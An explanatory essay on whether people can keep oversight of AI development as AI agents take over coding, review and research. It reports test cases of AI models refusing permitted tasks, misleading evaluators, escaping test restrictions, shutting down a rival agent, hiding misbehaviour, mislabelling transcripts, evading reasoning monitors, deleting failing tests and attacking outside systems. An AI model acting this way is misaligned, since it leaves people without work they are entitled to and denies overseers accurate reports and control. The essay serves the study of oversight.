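# Can people keep oversight of AI development as AI systems become more capable?

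## How AI systems are built and where people oversee the work

Frontier AI systems are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. A small number of companies build them, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. AI research and development (AI R&D) consists of writing code, preparing data, running experiments, training and testing models, and deciding what to try next. For most of the field's history, people directed every step. The companies now delegate a growing share of the work to AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to run code, operate other software and carry out long tasks without a prompt at every step. This delegation raises the question of oversight, meaning people's ability to see what an AI system or a development process is doing, to judge it, and to correct or stop it.

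### From data to release

In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gives a deliberately simple account of how a model is built. A company builds a large computer, trains a model on a very large body of unstructured data, and then applies other techniques to bring out the model's latent abilities. Development also includes several other stages, and people have different roles at each.

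Engineers start by collecting text, code and images. They write filters to remove useless or harmful material and decide how much of each kind of data to include. Some of the data now comes from AI models, and *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) describes such synthetic data as increasingly important. The corpus is too large for any team to read, so people check samples and trust the filters for the rest.

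In pre-training, the model predicts the next token (a word or a fragment of one) in many passages of text, and the training program adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the correct token more likely. Researchers choose the model's size and design, usually after many smaller experiments, and someone has to decide which result justifies a full-scale run. Staff watch for signs of failure during the run. Chan and colleagues call this job tricky because it depends on rules of thumb and improvised interventions.

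When people approve a pre-training run, it is hard for them to know what abilities the resulting model will have. OpenAI tracks perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next token in text held back from training; lower is better. On the company's main test set, the logarithm of perplexity fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to about 0.91 for GPT-4. It has since dropped below 0.8, where strong abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics emerged. Pachocki stresses that it was not at all clear in advance that these abilities would appear at those values.

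Post-training turns the raw predictor into a usable assistant or agent. Staff fine-tune it on examples of the behaviour they want and use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a scoring rule rewards the better attempts. People influence the model largely through these examples and scoring rules. A careless rule can teach the model to raise its score without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reads OpenAI's own curve as evidence that its progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to models that reason at length before answering.

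Staff then test the model by measuring its capabilities, including dangerous ones, and trying to provoke bad behaviour (red-teaming). They also choose what to test for, interpret ambiguous results, and decide whether the model may proceed.

Internal deployment, the use of a model inside the company that made it, often begins before any public release. Anthropic's staff, for instance, worked with Claude Mythos Preview while it was still an internal model. At this stage the new model starts writing code and running experiments for the next one. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), points out that companies have internal models more powerful than those the public can use. When managers decide at release who gets access and with what safeguards, the model may already have done much of its work on its successor.

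Real development is less orderly than this. The research organisation Epoch AI decided against sorting research tasks by training stage, partly because some tasks, such as writing experiment code, recur at several stages.

At every stage, someone does the work, someone reviews it, and someone decides what happens next. A company can hand each of these tasks to AI agents separately, and some have been handed over further than others. Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that its engineers now give Claude, its AI model, a goal and often let it choose the method. Review is also partly automated, with Claude reading proposed changes to the codebase before they are merged. When Anthropic tested this reviewer on old changes, it found that the reviewer would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. People still mostly decide which problems matter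 and which results to trust. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, concluded in November 2026 that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own, according to an Anthropic co-founder's summary in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

### Oversight and control

Laws and company policies often use "oversight" and "control" interchangeably. Manheim and Homewood (2025) distinguish them in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*. Control aims to prevent failures through technical or managerial means, before or during a system's operation. Oversight aims to detect failures, repair them, or create incentives against future ones, and it happens either after the fact or at the level of policy and governance. Manheim and Homewood call the two together "supervision."

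When an AI agent edits training code, for example, the company exercises control by running the agent on a machine with no internet connection, or by having a program block forbidden commands before they execute. An engineer who reads the agent's logs the next morning is providing oversight. Oversight can also prevent harm, but only in combination with control. If red-teamers find a dangerous flaw before release, someone still has to fix the flaw or withhold the model.

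Control and oversight both have preconditions that are harder to meet in AI research. Control without a person watching requires designers to specify in advance what the system may and may not do in every situation where the limits must hold. Engineers routinely do this for fuel injectors. Manheim and Homewood draw on control theory to argue that it becomes impossible when the context changes or when nothing constrains the system's scope of action, and research is open-ended almost by definition. Oversight requires someone who understands the system well enough to notice when something has gone wrong. Putting a person "in the loop" guarantees neither control nor oversight, since a worker who approves decisions the system has in effect already made adds what Manheim and Homewood call "a veneer of human oversight".

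The distinction between oversight and control is partly a matter of convention. Manheim and Homewood give the example of an automated factory line with a human inspector at the end. A manager can describe the inspector as overseeing the line from outside, or describe the line and inspector as one system with a built-in control. Writers on AI R&D tend to define oversight broadly enough to include control. For Chan and colleagues, an actor has oversight of the process to the extent that the actor understands it and exercises informed control over it. This broader definition is more useful for AI development because people need both to recognize a problem and to be able to stop the work. The narrower distinction still helps identify whether understanding or control is missing.

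### What could go wrong, and how fast

Misalignment means that an AI system pursues goals or takes actions its developers did not intend. A minor example is an agent that deletes a failing test so that its code appears to pass. Misalignment differs from an ordinary malfunction, but Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) treat both as possible triggers of a loss of control in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research. They expect that malfunctions might still occur occasionally even if researchers solved alignment.

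Loss of control generally means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system, temporarily or permanently, but definitions differ on how severe and lasting the loss must be. The Singapore Consensus, a 2025 statement of research priorities, requires that there be "no clear path to regaining control". The definition in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI does not necessarily imply that the loss is irreversible. The definition in a bill by US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal is much broader and appears to include a system that merely behaves contrary to its instructions.

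Stix and colleagues grade events by severity (how many people an event affects, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm). A "deviation" causes some harm and is fairly easy to contain. A "bounded" loss of control does great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. A "strict" loss is permanent and maximally severe, as with human extinction. The grading is useful because it gives an escaped test agent and human extinction different labels. However, the report excludes human disempowerment as too uncertain, and many researchers worry about a future in which people survive but can't change course.

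Recursive self-improvement and an intelligence explosion are different things, though the terms are often used interchangeably. Recursive self-improvement, in its full form, means that an AI system designs and develops its own successor without people. An intelligence explosion is a sharp acceleration of AI progress caused by AI doing AI R&D, with years of progress compressed into months or less. *RSI Is the New AGI* traces this idea to the mathematician I. J. Good in 1965.

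Automation can advance a long way without an explosion. Chan and colleagues name a limited supply of computing power and the friction of fitting AI into real organisations as things that could dampen any acceleration. Human work can be a brake as well. The Decoder, in *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*, invokes Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. If AI speeds up a share *p* of the work by a factor *s*, and the rest takes as long as before, the whole goes faster by

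1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

If AI does nine tenths of the work ten times faster, the whole process runs about 5.3 times faster. Even if AI did that share instantly, the process could run at most ten times faster, because people would still take just as long to do the remaining tenth. Much of that tenth is likely to be oversight, in the form of reviewing and deciding, so a company in a hurry has an ongoing reason to hand that work to AI too.

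Epoch AI's *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026) cautions that, on some definitions, an explosion could start well before full automation, because AI would already be giving researchers a large boost. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, adds that such extreme scenarios may be difficult to detect or to rule out in advance. Evidence that AI does more of the research is therefore useful for assessing an explosion only alongside evidence about speed.

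### Levels of automation

Epoch AI proposed a scale for measuring how much AI research is done by AI. It modelled the proposal on O*NET, a US database that breaks about 1,000 occupations down into tasks. Epoch AI listed more than sixty tasks at a frontier AI company and rated each from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. These ratings are now called automation levels, AL0 to AL5. The table applies them to one everyday job, finding out why a training run keeps crashing.

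| Level | AI's part in the task | The crashing training run |
|---|---|---|
| AL0 | None | An engineer reads the logs, forms a guess and tests it. |
| AL1 | Marginal: an occasional convenience | The engineer asks a chatbot what an error message means, then carries on as before. |
| AL2 | Assists: speeds up parts, while a person drives and reviews everything | The AI writes a script to search the logs. The engineer checks the script and plans every test. |
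| AL3 | Collaborates: does large pieces under close direction | The AI runs a batch of tests and drafts a fix. The engineer chooses which suspect to pursue and assembles the solution. |
| AL4 | Leads: completes most of the task from a general request | The engineer asks for the cause. The AI picks the tests, isolates the fault and proposes a fix, which the engineer approves. |
| AL5 | Autonomous: works end to end with little or no human involvement | The AI notices the crashes, decides that they matter, finds the cause and installs the fix. |

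The AL4 row is close to a case that Anthropic describes. A routine upgrade had begun to crash tens of thousands of training jobs, and an engineer gave Claude access to the computing cluster and little else. Claude tried one setting at a time, traced the crashes to an obscure debugging flag, and confirmed a fix in about two hours. Anthropic has adopted the scale for a published index of its own work, on which Claude led 26 percent of the measured R&D in August 2026 and had reached AL5 in none of it, as Mint reports in *AI's role in building AI surging?*

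Epoch AI calls its ratings quite subjective, but a more important limitation for oversight is that the scale measures how much the AI does and captures little about how well the person supervises. An engineer who glances at the summary and clicks "approve" is working at AL4, the same level as one who reproduces the crash, reads the fix and considers what else it might break.

### Demand, capacity and the gap

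Chan and colleagues define three terms for describing oversight of AI R&D. Oversight demand is how much oversight the R&D process needs. Oversight capacity is the ability to provide it, including expertise and resources such as staff time and monitoring tools. The oversight gap is the difference between demand and the oversight that people actually achieve. Capacity does not directly determine the gap, because an organisation can have the means to check its work but fail to use them because of haste, cost or negligence.

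A team that can carefully review 100 code changes a week can keep up if it receives 100. If AI agents raise the number to 300 and the team's capacity stays the same, 200 changes go without careful review. If a deadline then leads the team to review only 60, that number rises to 240, even though the team could have reviewed 100. Counting changes is a crude way to measure how much review is needed, because one change to a scoring rule may deserve more attention than fifty changes to a web page. The need for review also grows with the stakes, and faster progress could make a single decision, such as whether to train the next model, far more consequential than it is today.

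Automation can make oversight of AI development easier or harder. Agents that take over routine coding free people to supervise, though a company may use that time to make its models more capable instead. Agents also leave extensive logs of their work, and a company can monitor them continuously, which no human workforce would accept. More capable systems may make fewer mistakes, and AI tools may find mistakes that people miss. But AI research could produce results that people struggle to follow. A company may employ fewer researchers, and those who remain may lose the detailed knowledge of a codebase that comes from working in it. If very few people remain, a handful of executives could also end up making decisions about dangerous capabilities with hardly anyone in a position to check them.

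Whether oversight can keep up with AI development is an empirical question, and researchers have barely begun to measure it. Chan and colleagues propose metrics such as how researchers divide their time, how often reviewers miss AI errors, and how often AI systems subvert the process. In September 2026 Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reported the company's own figures on AI-led research, the oversight of agents and the division of computing power. There is no agreed figure for how much oversight is enough. Chan and colleagues don't set one because different actors will trade safety against cost and speed differently, and they analyse changes in the demand for oversight rather than its absolute level.

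Overseeing how AI systems are built differs from supervising a finished product because errors can spread further. A lawyer who checks a chatbot's draft can throw it away, and a missed error mostly harms one case. An error in a data filter or a scoring rule can affect every copy of the resulting model. It may also carry over into the models that this one helps build, including those that staff rely on to check the work. The question is whether people can still understand the development process well enough, and soon enough, to change or stop it as AI systems take over more of the work, the review and perhaps the decisions.

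## The view that risk is manageable while people build AI directly

Many researchers accept that AI systems may be misaligned and still think the danger is manageable as long as people do most of the work of building them. Nobody has to prove that a model has good goals for this reasoning to work. What matters is that a faulty or hostile model can affect its successors only through people, who write the code, run the tests and decide what happens next. The argument has five premises:

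1. Human work limits the pace of development, which leaves time to notice faults.
2. The builders understand what they have made.
3. A project needs many staff, and any of them can object or refuse to take part.
4. The system under construction does not shape its own training or tests.
5. Each release teaches the developer something before the next one.

If all five premises hold, people should find most errors while they can still correct them. One premise can fail without undermining the others. For example, a team that doesn't fully understand its model might still catch a fault if it has months to look.

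### From Good's proviso to a red line

I. J. Good first described an intelligence explosion in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design better ones. It would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

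Good's proviso makes safety depend on the machine's docility. People only have to ask the machine for instructions and follow them. Good offered no method for making a machine docile or for checking its advice.

Nearly sixty years later, Chinese and Western scientists at a series of meetings called the International Dialogues on AI Safety proposed a safeguard that depends on people. Their 2024 consensus statement sets a red line against AI systems that can replicate themselves or make themselves more capable without "explicit human approval and assistance" (quoted in Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*).

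Approval and assistance are separate requirements. One executive can give approval in a second. Assistance means that people contribute work the system can't do without, which slows development and gives them some knowledge of what they are building. If an AI system did all the research and a manager only signed off on it, there would be approval but no assistance. Bodkin and colleagues argue that even the approval would be meaningless if the manager did not understand the output.

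Such a line is hard to locate in practice. Claude already helps write the code for later versions of Claude, with people's approval and some help from them, and the statement sets no minimum for either. Bodkin and colleagues cite a survey by Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) in which 14 of 25 AI researchers ranked automated AI R&D as a serious or primary risk. Researchers in the survey doubted that anyone could define an effective red line for it. One said that the more concrete the line, the less it would have to do with the intelligence explosion people fear.

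### The companies' version

Anthropic describes three possible futures. Progress could stall, AI systems could build their own successors, or AI could do much of the development while people "continue to set research directions and judge results". Anthropic thinks the evidence currently favours the third, in which people and AI systems would together build the tools for verifying AI output.

Anthropic is more worried about this middle scenario than about a stall, because events would move faster and leave less room to prepare. It lists mass surveillance and individually tailored manipulation among the possible harms. But the only scenario in which it discusses misalignment compounding until people lose control is the one where models build their successors.

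In a statement quoted by Fortune (2026), OpenAI similarly says of its own work that people still set research priorities, judge which results to pursue, and "decide whether to scale, pause, or deploy systems".

Pachocki (2026) gives a more conditional version in *An Alien Mind*, an essay OpenAI published in September. He expects the current speed of progress could continue into recursive self-improvement, and OpenAI directs its research towards it because he sees no other way to stay at the frontier. Yet he does not think greatly accelerating the research is right for the field as a whole. He thinks the hard part of automating AI research is keeping people part of the improvement process. He would aim the automated research at alignment and monitoring and build safety cases, which are structured arguments with evidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use. He would also have developers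 coordinate to slow down when confidence in these measures falls behind. He believes no company has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed "for much longer".

Both companies thus keep the approval that the 2024 statement demands, while their staff supply a shrinking share of the assistance.

### Time to notice faults

Human work slows AI development. As Claude began to produce more code, Anthropic found that human review had become a new bottleneck. Fortune reports that at OpenAI, more than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours still needed at least one human intervention, and that researchers delegated very little high-level planning. This effect has weakened, though. METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to KSL's *Anthropic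 rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

Slower progress helps only if someone finds faults in the time available. In January 2026 an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 attacked an outside organisation's machine during a badly configured security test. Anthropic did not disclose the attack until September, when SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models' 'biased reasoning'* described it as newly discovered. By then the company had trained and released more capable models.

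The risk depends on how long a fault takes to find compared with how long a company takes to build its next model. Suppose a fault takes eight months to find and the company builds a new model every four. It will have built two more models before anyone knows about the fault, or four if development becomes twice as fast and detection does not speed up. So even when human work limits the speed of development, development can still be too fast for people to catch errors in time.

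### What the builders understand

Pachocki describes AI as "grown more than designed". Training produces a system whose overall behaviour nobody can fully describe, though researchers can identify small mechanisms inside it, much as neuroscientists do with brains. Pachocki regards large training runs as experiments that sometimes surprise the people running them, and he finds the results harder to interpret as the systems become more capable. Developers did not fully understand their models even when people wrote nearly all of the code, so automation didn't create this problem.

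The premise that builders understand what they build is more plausible for the process than for the resulting model. Builders can know which data they used, what a scoring rule rewards and why they chose it. Bodkin and colleagues make a similar distinction in their proposal for comprehension audits, in which staff explain a piece of research to an independent examiner without help from AI. Staff would need a thorough understanding of the design, the code's behaviour and the process, and good familiarity with the main findings. The examiner would not expect them to explain the root causes of a model's behaviour beyond what the industry understands.

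People are also finding it harder to follow the development process. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, who says he barely looks at raw code any more and his colleagues increasingly depend on models "even to perceive the world". Another OpenAI researcher, who posts as roon, says people were still reading the code one or one and a half model generations ago.

These are two people's impressions, but there is also experimental evidence. In randomised experiments with developers learning a new programming library, Shen and Tamkin (2026) found that using AI impaired their conceptual understanding, code reading and debugging. The result may not fully apply to experts who direct research, because the developers were beginners with the library. Bodkin and colleagues expect the volume of AI output to overwhelm human oversight long before any of it becomes too difficult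 for an expert to follow. If they are right, companies could preserve understanding for some time by producing less or employing more reviewers.

### Staff who can refuse

When an AI project needs thousands of people, an executive who wanted to skip a safety test or hide a bad result would have to rely on staff who might refuse, complain or go to the press.

People do object. David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports that accompany OpenAI's major launches, resigned in 2026 and publicly criticised the company's safety culture. thezvi, in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, describes a growing group of employees who have quit in protest, and credits one of them, Jacob Coxon of Anthropic, with tipping opinion towards slower development. Resignations show that staff can leave and attract attention, but they are weak support for the premise because the company keeps the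 project and loses a critic. Robinson argues that specific rules or new laws are not enough and that the companies' culture has to change. thezvi agrees that culture matters, and adds that no set of rules can withstand people determined to game it.

Automation reduces the number of people who could object to an experiment and makes those who remain less likely to hear about it. In Anthropic's middle scenario, a company of 100 people could do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. One Anthropic employee recalls that colleagues used to ask each other for small favours, such as help with a script, and that each request created "a little mutual awareness". Claude now handles many of these requests. Fortune reports that several teams at OpenAI have stopped holding office hours for troubleshooting because agents do much of that work.

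AI agents can refuse tasks too, but their refusals are a poor substitute for people's refusals. Claude Mythos 5 sometimes resisted permitted tasks that it judged harmful, according to ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ*. Anthropic is concerned that a model that acts on its own standards is harder to predict.

### Independent training and tests

A check is most useful when the model being tested has no influence over it. If people write the scoring rules, choose the training data and design the tests, a misaligned model can mislead them only through its answers and actions.

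Developers now use AI models to check other AI models and their own work. One common way to train a model for good behaviour is to score its actions against a set of written principles, and Pachocki notes that an AI usually does the scoring. At Anthropic, a Claude model judges whether Claude's coding sessions succeeded. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues give a reason to worry about this practice. In high-stakes simulations, they found cases in which a frontier model mislabelled transcripts to influence what happened downstream. A model that did this to real training data would influence what its successor learned. These cases show that models can behave this way, but not how often they would do so in ordinary work, because the researchers built the scenarios.

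OpenAI's reasoning models work through a problem in words, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and monitors can read this text for signs of trouble. The company tries not to reward or penalise the text during training, so that a model has no direct incentive to hide a bad plan in it. Pachocki reports that OpenAI can rely on this method less and less. The models' reasoning increasingly mixes with messages to people and to other AI systems, and developers have to supervise many of those messages. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and newer ones can do more without putting their reasoning into words. Pachocki hopes that further research, including monitors with access to the network's internal activity, can recover some of what OpenAI has lost.

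### Lessons from each release

Public use exposes a model to far more situations than its developer can test. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low. METR found some of the supporting claims weak, but its confidence came partly from weeks of public use without a major incident. Pachocki adds that two important safety techniques, training on human feedback and chain-of-thought monitoring, emerged from work on more capable models, so developers could hardly have perfected them beforehand.

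However, the public release often comes late. Anthropic had Mythos-class models in February 2026 and made them generally available in June, according to its chief executive, Dario Amodei, whose account thezvi reproduces in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. In between, the company gave access to a limited set of partners for cyberdefence. The delay had a safety purpose, but it also meant most outsiders could learn about the models only months after Anthropic had them. Some of the 2026 incidents involved models that no company had released.

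The lessons from one model also have to apply to the next. Pachocki concedes that the field has no satisfactory theory of how a model's trained behaviour carries over to unfamiliar situations, and he doubts that researchers can develop one soon without help from more powerful AI. Several months without incident with one model are therefore limited evidence of how a stronger one will behave, especially if people give it more freedom.

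### Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report

Anthropic explains much of this reasoning in its risk reports, which it expects to publish every three to six months. These reports are broader assessments than the system cards that accompany each new model.

The misalignment argument goes back to a 2025 pilot in which Anthropic rated the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 as "very low but not negligible", according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). The rating concerned autonomous actions that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe, so Anthropic could observe real misbehaviour and still rate the risk as very low. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which covers Claude Mythos Preview, draws on experience with earlier models, monitoring of the training process, and evidence about the model's ability to reason opaquely, keep secrets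 and act carefully and decisively. A model with bad intentions would need these abilities to do serious harm unnoticed.

In its August 2026 report on Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased model it calls Model 2, Anthropic raised its rating from "very low" to "low". ITmedia attributes the change to the models' behaviour in tests. Mythos 5 misled evaluators about the quality of its work and tried to get around the restrictions of its test environment. In one experiment where several Claude agents shared a workspace and competed for resources, Mythos 5 shut down a rival. It also hid its own bad behaviour from the evaluation. Security tests also raised concern that a model might make its actions harder for monitoring systems to detect.

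Anthropic observed this behaviour under controlled and deliberately extreme conditions, which makes a "low" rating easier to defend than if it had occurred in everyday use. But according to ITmedia, Anthropic acknowledges that a model may show abilities under pressure that ordinary benchmarks miss, so good test results don't guarantee good behaviour in a complex real setting.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the argument on METR's behalf in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. According to thezvi's summary, they accepted that the risk was low but disputed the methodology. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but redacted nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions in response to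 the company's comments. A review on these terms can find weak reasoning, but it has little chance of finding a problem that Anthropic overlooked or left out.

METR had reached a similarly mixed conclusion before. In May, METR (2026) accepted Anthropic's conclusion that its February models posed very little risk from automated R&D, but found the evidence in the company's report inadequate and relied instead on evidence that had appeared since the report's release. Much of METR's confidence in these earlier reviews thus came from what the models of the day had done in public rather than from Anthropic's written case, so it has to be established again for each new model. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low for the models of mid-July, but considered it plausible that they had already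 crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

### Safer than the alternative

The five premises give reasons to think that development led by people is safer than development led by AI, but they don't establish how much risk remains. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi found some of the August disclosures alarming but was still slightly reassured, because he had expected mistakes at least as bad.

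People were in charge when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and when Claude models attacked outside organisations during security tests. SC Media reports that human error contributed to the Claude incidents, because the models had internet access that their instructions said they did not have. Anthropic told Congress that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", in a letter that it later walked back. Either human error alone was enough to put real systems at risk, or the models' goals or judgement were also to blame and people failed to catch the problem before it reached those systems.

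The comparison also covers only one developer at a time. A company that keeps people involved at every step may still face danger from a competitor that does not. Pachocki thinks the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly is the need to defend against other AI systems, although he rejects racing ahead at all costs.

Another weakness of treating the premises as five separate safeguards is that the same change undermines most of them. When a company gives agents the work of writing and checking code, development speeds up, staff understand less of it, fewer colleagues see it, and AI takes over more of the testing. People can keep the power to hold back the next model for longer, since that depends on who makes the decision. But they would decide with less time and less first-hand knowledge than the argument assumes. Work at AL4, where a person approves what the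 AI has done, is already like this.

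## The view that people will stay in control even when AI does most of the work

Some researchers expect AI to do most AI research but don't expect people to lose control of it. They usually think progress will not accelerate uncontrollably, because much of what limits it lies outside the AI systems, and that people can keep authority over AI with the methods they use for other powerful technologies, such as audits, limits on access and regulation. These two beliefs rest on different evidence, and one could be true even if the other is false.

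The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor defend this view in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, so "normal" does not mean minor. They regard AI as a tool that people can and should control, and they argue that keeping control requires neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs.

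### Slow diffusion

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between inventing an AI method, building products with it, getting people to adopt those products, and changing firms and laws so that the technology can spread. Methods can improve suddenly, but the later stages take much longer, and Narayanan and Kapoor think most benefits and risks arise there.

They had earlier compiled about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting crime or child maltreatment. Most used decades-old statistical techniques. Safety is a major reason for using older techniques, because complex models fail in ways that are hard to catch in testing. One hospital tool for predicting sepsis seemed accurate in its maker's tests but missed two thirds of cases in real hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do after they suspect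 an infection.

Electrification was slow because factories gained little from electric motors until their owners redesigned the buildings and the work around them. The productivity benefits took nearly 40 years to show up in statistics. In *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary* (2026), Narayanan told the political scientist Yascha Mounk that he expects something similar for AI, with the main effects arriving over decades.

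The evidence that AI is adopted slowly is much stronger for hospitals and factories than for AI companies. A hospital has to satisfy regulators and retrain its staff, while an AI company can put a new model to work on its own code almost immediately. The company is often the model's developer, user and only inspector. Slow adoption could therefore give the rest of society time to adapt without slowing AI research.

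Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the speed of research matters less than it seems because harm comes from deployment. But deployment includes a developer's internal use of its own systems, which can also harm outsiders. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face did so during an internal test, without any product launch or customer adoption.

### Bottlenecks in AI research

The argument that there is a speed limit inside AI companies starts with Amdahl's law, which implies that the work people still do at their own pace limits how much the whole process can speed up. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue more generally in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* that progress can go only as fast as its slowest component.

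Research judgement may be one such component. Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents research questions from two unpublished projects. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results. In a September 2026 comment on Anthropic's automation figures, Narayanan sets such limitations aside because developers might soon overcome them. He predicts that AI will be able to do anything people understand well enough to specify as a task, and that people will do the hard-to-formalise work between tasks. He also worries that researchers who use similar models will converge on similar ideas. Individual researchers could then produce more while the field advances no faster.

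Computing power is another possible bottleneck. A company with a million AI researchers would still have to run their experiments on a limited number of chips. Small experiments need little computing power, but an idea that works on a small model may fail on a large one. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) concludes from limited data that better software alone could not cause an intelligence explosion if experiments need proportionally more computing power as the largest training runs grow. Nobody yet knows whether they do. Researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models, and AI might improve those extrapolations.

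Some steps also take time no matter how many researchers are available. A frontier training run can last three months or more. Companies can partly avoid the wait by repeatedly improving an existing model after its main training, though how far this can go is unclear. Other research has to happen in sequence because each experiment depends on the last. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* describes a case in which automation raises the rate of growth without making it accelerate indefinitely, because methods for dividing research among many workers improve too slowly. Tom Reed argues in *Automating R&D is not sufficient for superintelligence* (2026) that AI can become good at solving problems in general only by encountering real problems in the outside world, which requires slow and expensive deployment.

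These limits don't all help people stay in control. A shortage of chips slows research whether or not people oversee it. But when the slow step is a person reviewing code or deciding whether to train a model, a company can speed up by removing that person. The table shows how much speed it would gain under Amdahl's law.

| Share of the work people still do | AI does the rest 10 times faster | AI does the rest 100 times faster | Ceiling with infinitely fast AI |
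|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.3 times | 9.2 times | 10 times |
| 5% | 6.9 times | 16.8 times | 20 times |
| 1% | 9.2 times | 50.3 times | 100 times |

The faster AI does its part of the work, the more there is to gain from removing the remaining human steps. When AI works 10 times faster than people, cutting the human share of the work from 10 to 5 percent speeds up the whole job as much as doubling the AI's speed. When AI works 100 times faster, doubling its speed raises the overall speedup only from 9.2 to 9.6 times, while the same cut in the human share raises it to 16.8 times.

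The calculation covers time but not quality. If the company removes a review that would have caught a serious error, it may later lose more time than it saved. Narayanan and Kapoor expect such losses to act as a natural check. They recognise that companies will always be tempted to let AI complete larger tasks without people, but they think poorly controlled AI will make too many errors to be good business. This check is weaker when a fault stays hidden for months, as Claude's January 2026 attack on an outside machine did, or when the errors harm people outside the company.

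### How strong the feedback loop is

Bottlenecks might make AI research speed up less than expected. An intelligence explosion also requires each improvement to make the next one come sooner. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), the technologist and science-fiction writer Ramez Naam argues that this effect is currently far too weak. He estimates that the feedback loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself.

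Naam expects AI to improve itself autonomously at some point. He distinguishes five types of self-improvement, from tools that make researchers more productive, through greater autonomy with diminishing returns, to a runaway loop that leads to superintelligence. He sees real progress on the first two types, with AI helping researchers and powerful models helping to train smaller ones. He doubts the runaway type will follow without a major conceptual breakthrough, but he expects superhuman AI in narrow fields such as formal mathematics, where a computer can check answers and generate unlimited training data.

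Much of Naam's evidence comes from OpenAI's records of its own research. On tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, OpenAI's models succeeded without human help 86 percent of the time. Over the first seven months of 2026, they succeeded 80 percent of the time on tasks that would take a person about 15 minutes, and they did no better in July than on average. METR, by contrast, estimated from its benchmark that Claude Mythos Preview could complete 80 percent of coding tasks that take people three hours. Extrapolating from benchmarks, Naam would expect OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to reach the same success rate on tasks of about four hours, 16 times the length in OpenAI's research records.

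Naam acknowledges that the two sets of tasks are not directly comparable. The flat trend is also hard to interpret, because researchers may give a better model harder tasks, which would hide its improvement. The figures stop in July, before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. The figures are still good evidence that benchmarks overstate how long AI can do real research without help, but they are weaker evidence about how long that will remain true.

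Chan, Winter and colleagues, a group that includes OpenAI's Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark, are more worried about a runaway loop. They use a simple model from the economics of innovation. Let *A* be the quality of AI software and *E* the effective amount of research labour. Software then improves at the rate

d*A*/d*t* = *A*^(1 − β) × *E*^λ.

Here λ measures how much extra labour speeds up research, and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as the software improves. Once AI does all the research, better software also means more or better researchers, so the model assumes that *E* grows in proportion to *A*. The percentage growth rate of *A* is then proportional to *A*^(λ − β). Progress accelerates if the ratio *r* = λ/β is above 1 and slows if *r* is below 1, because the AI workforce then grows too slowly to offset the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas.

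An earlier analysis by Ho and Whitfill (2025) gives central estimates of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. Using the averages λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, Chan, Winter and colleagues calculate that each doubling of software quality would take about 76 percent as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress would be ten times faster after about 17 months, so a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

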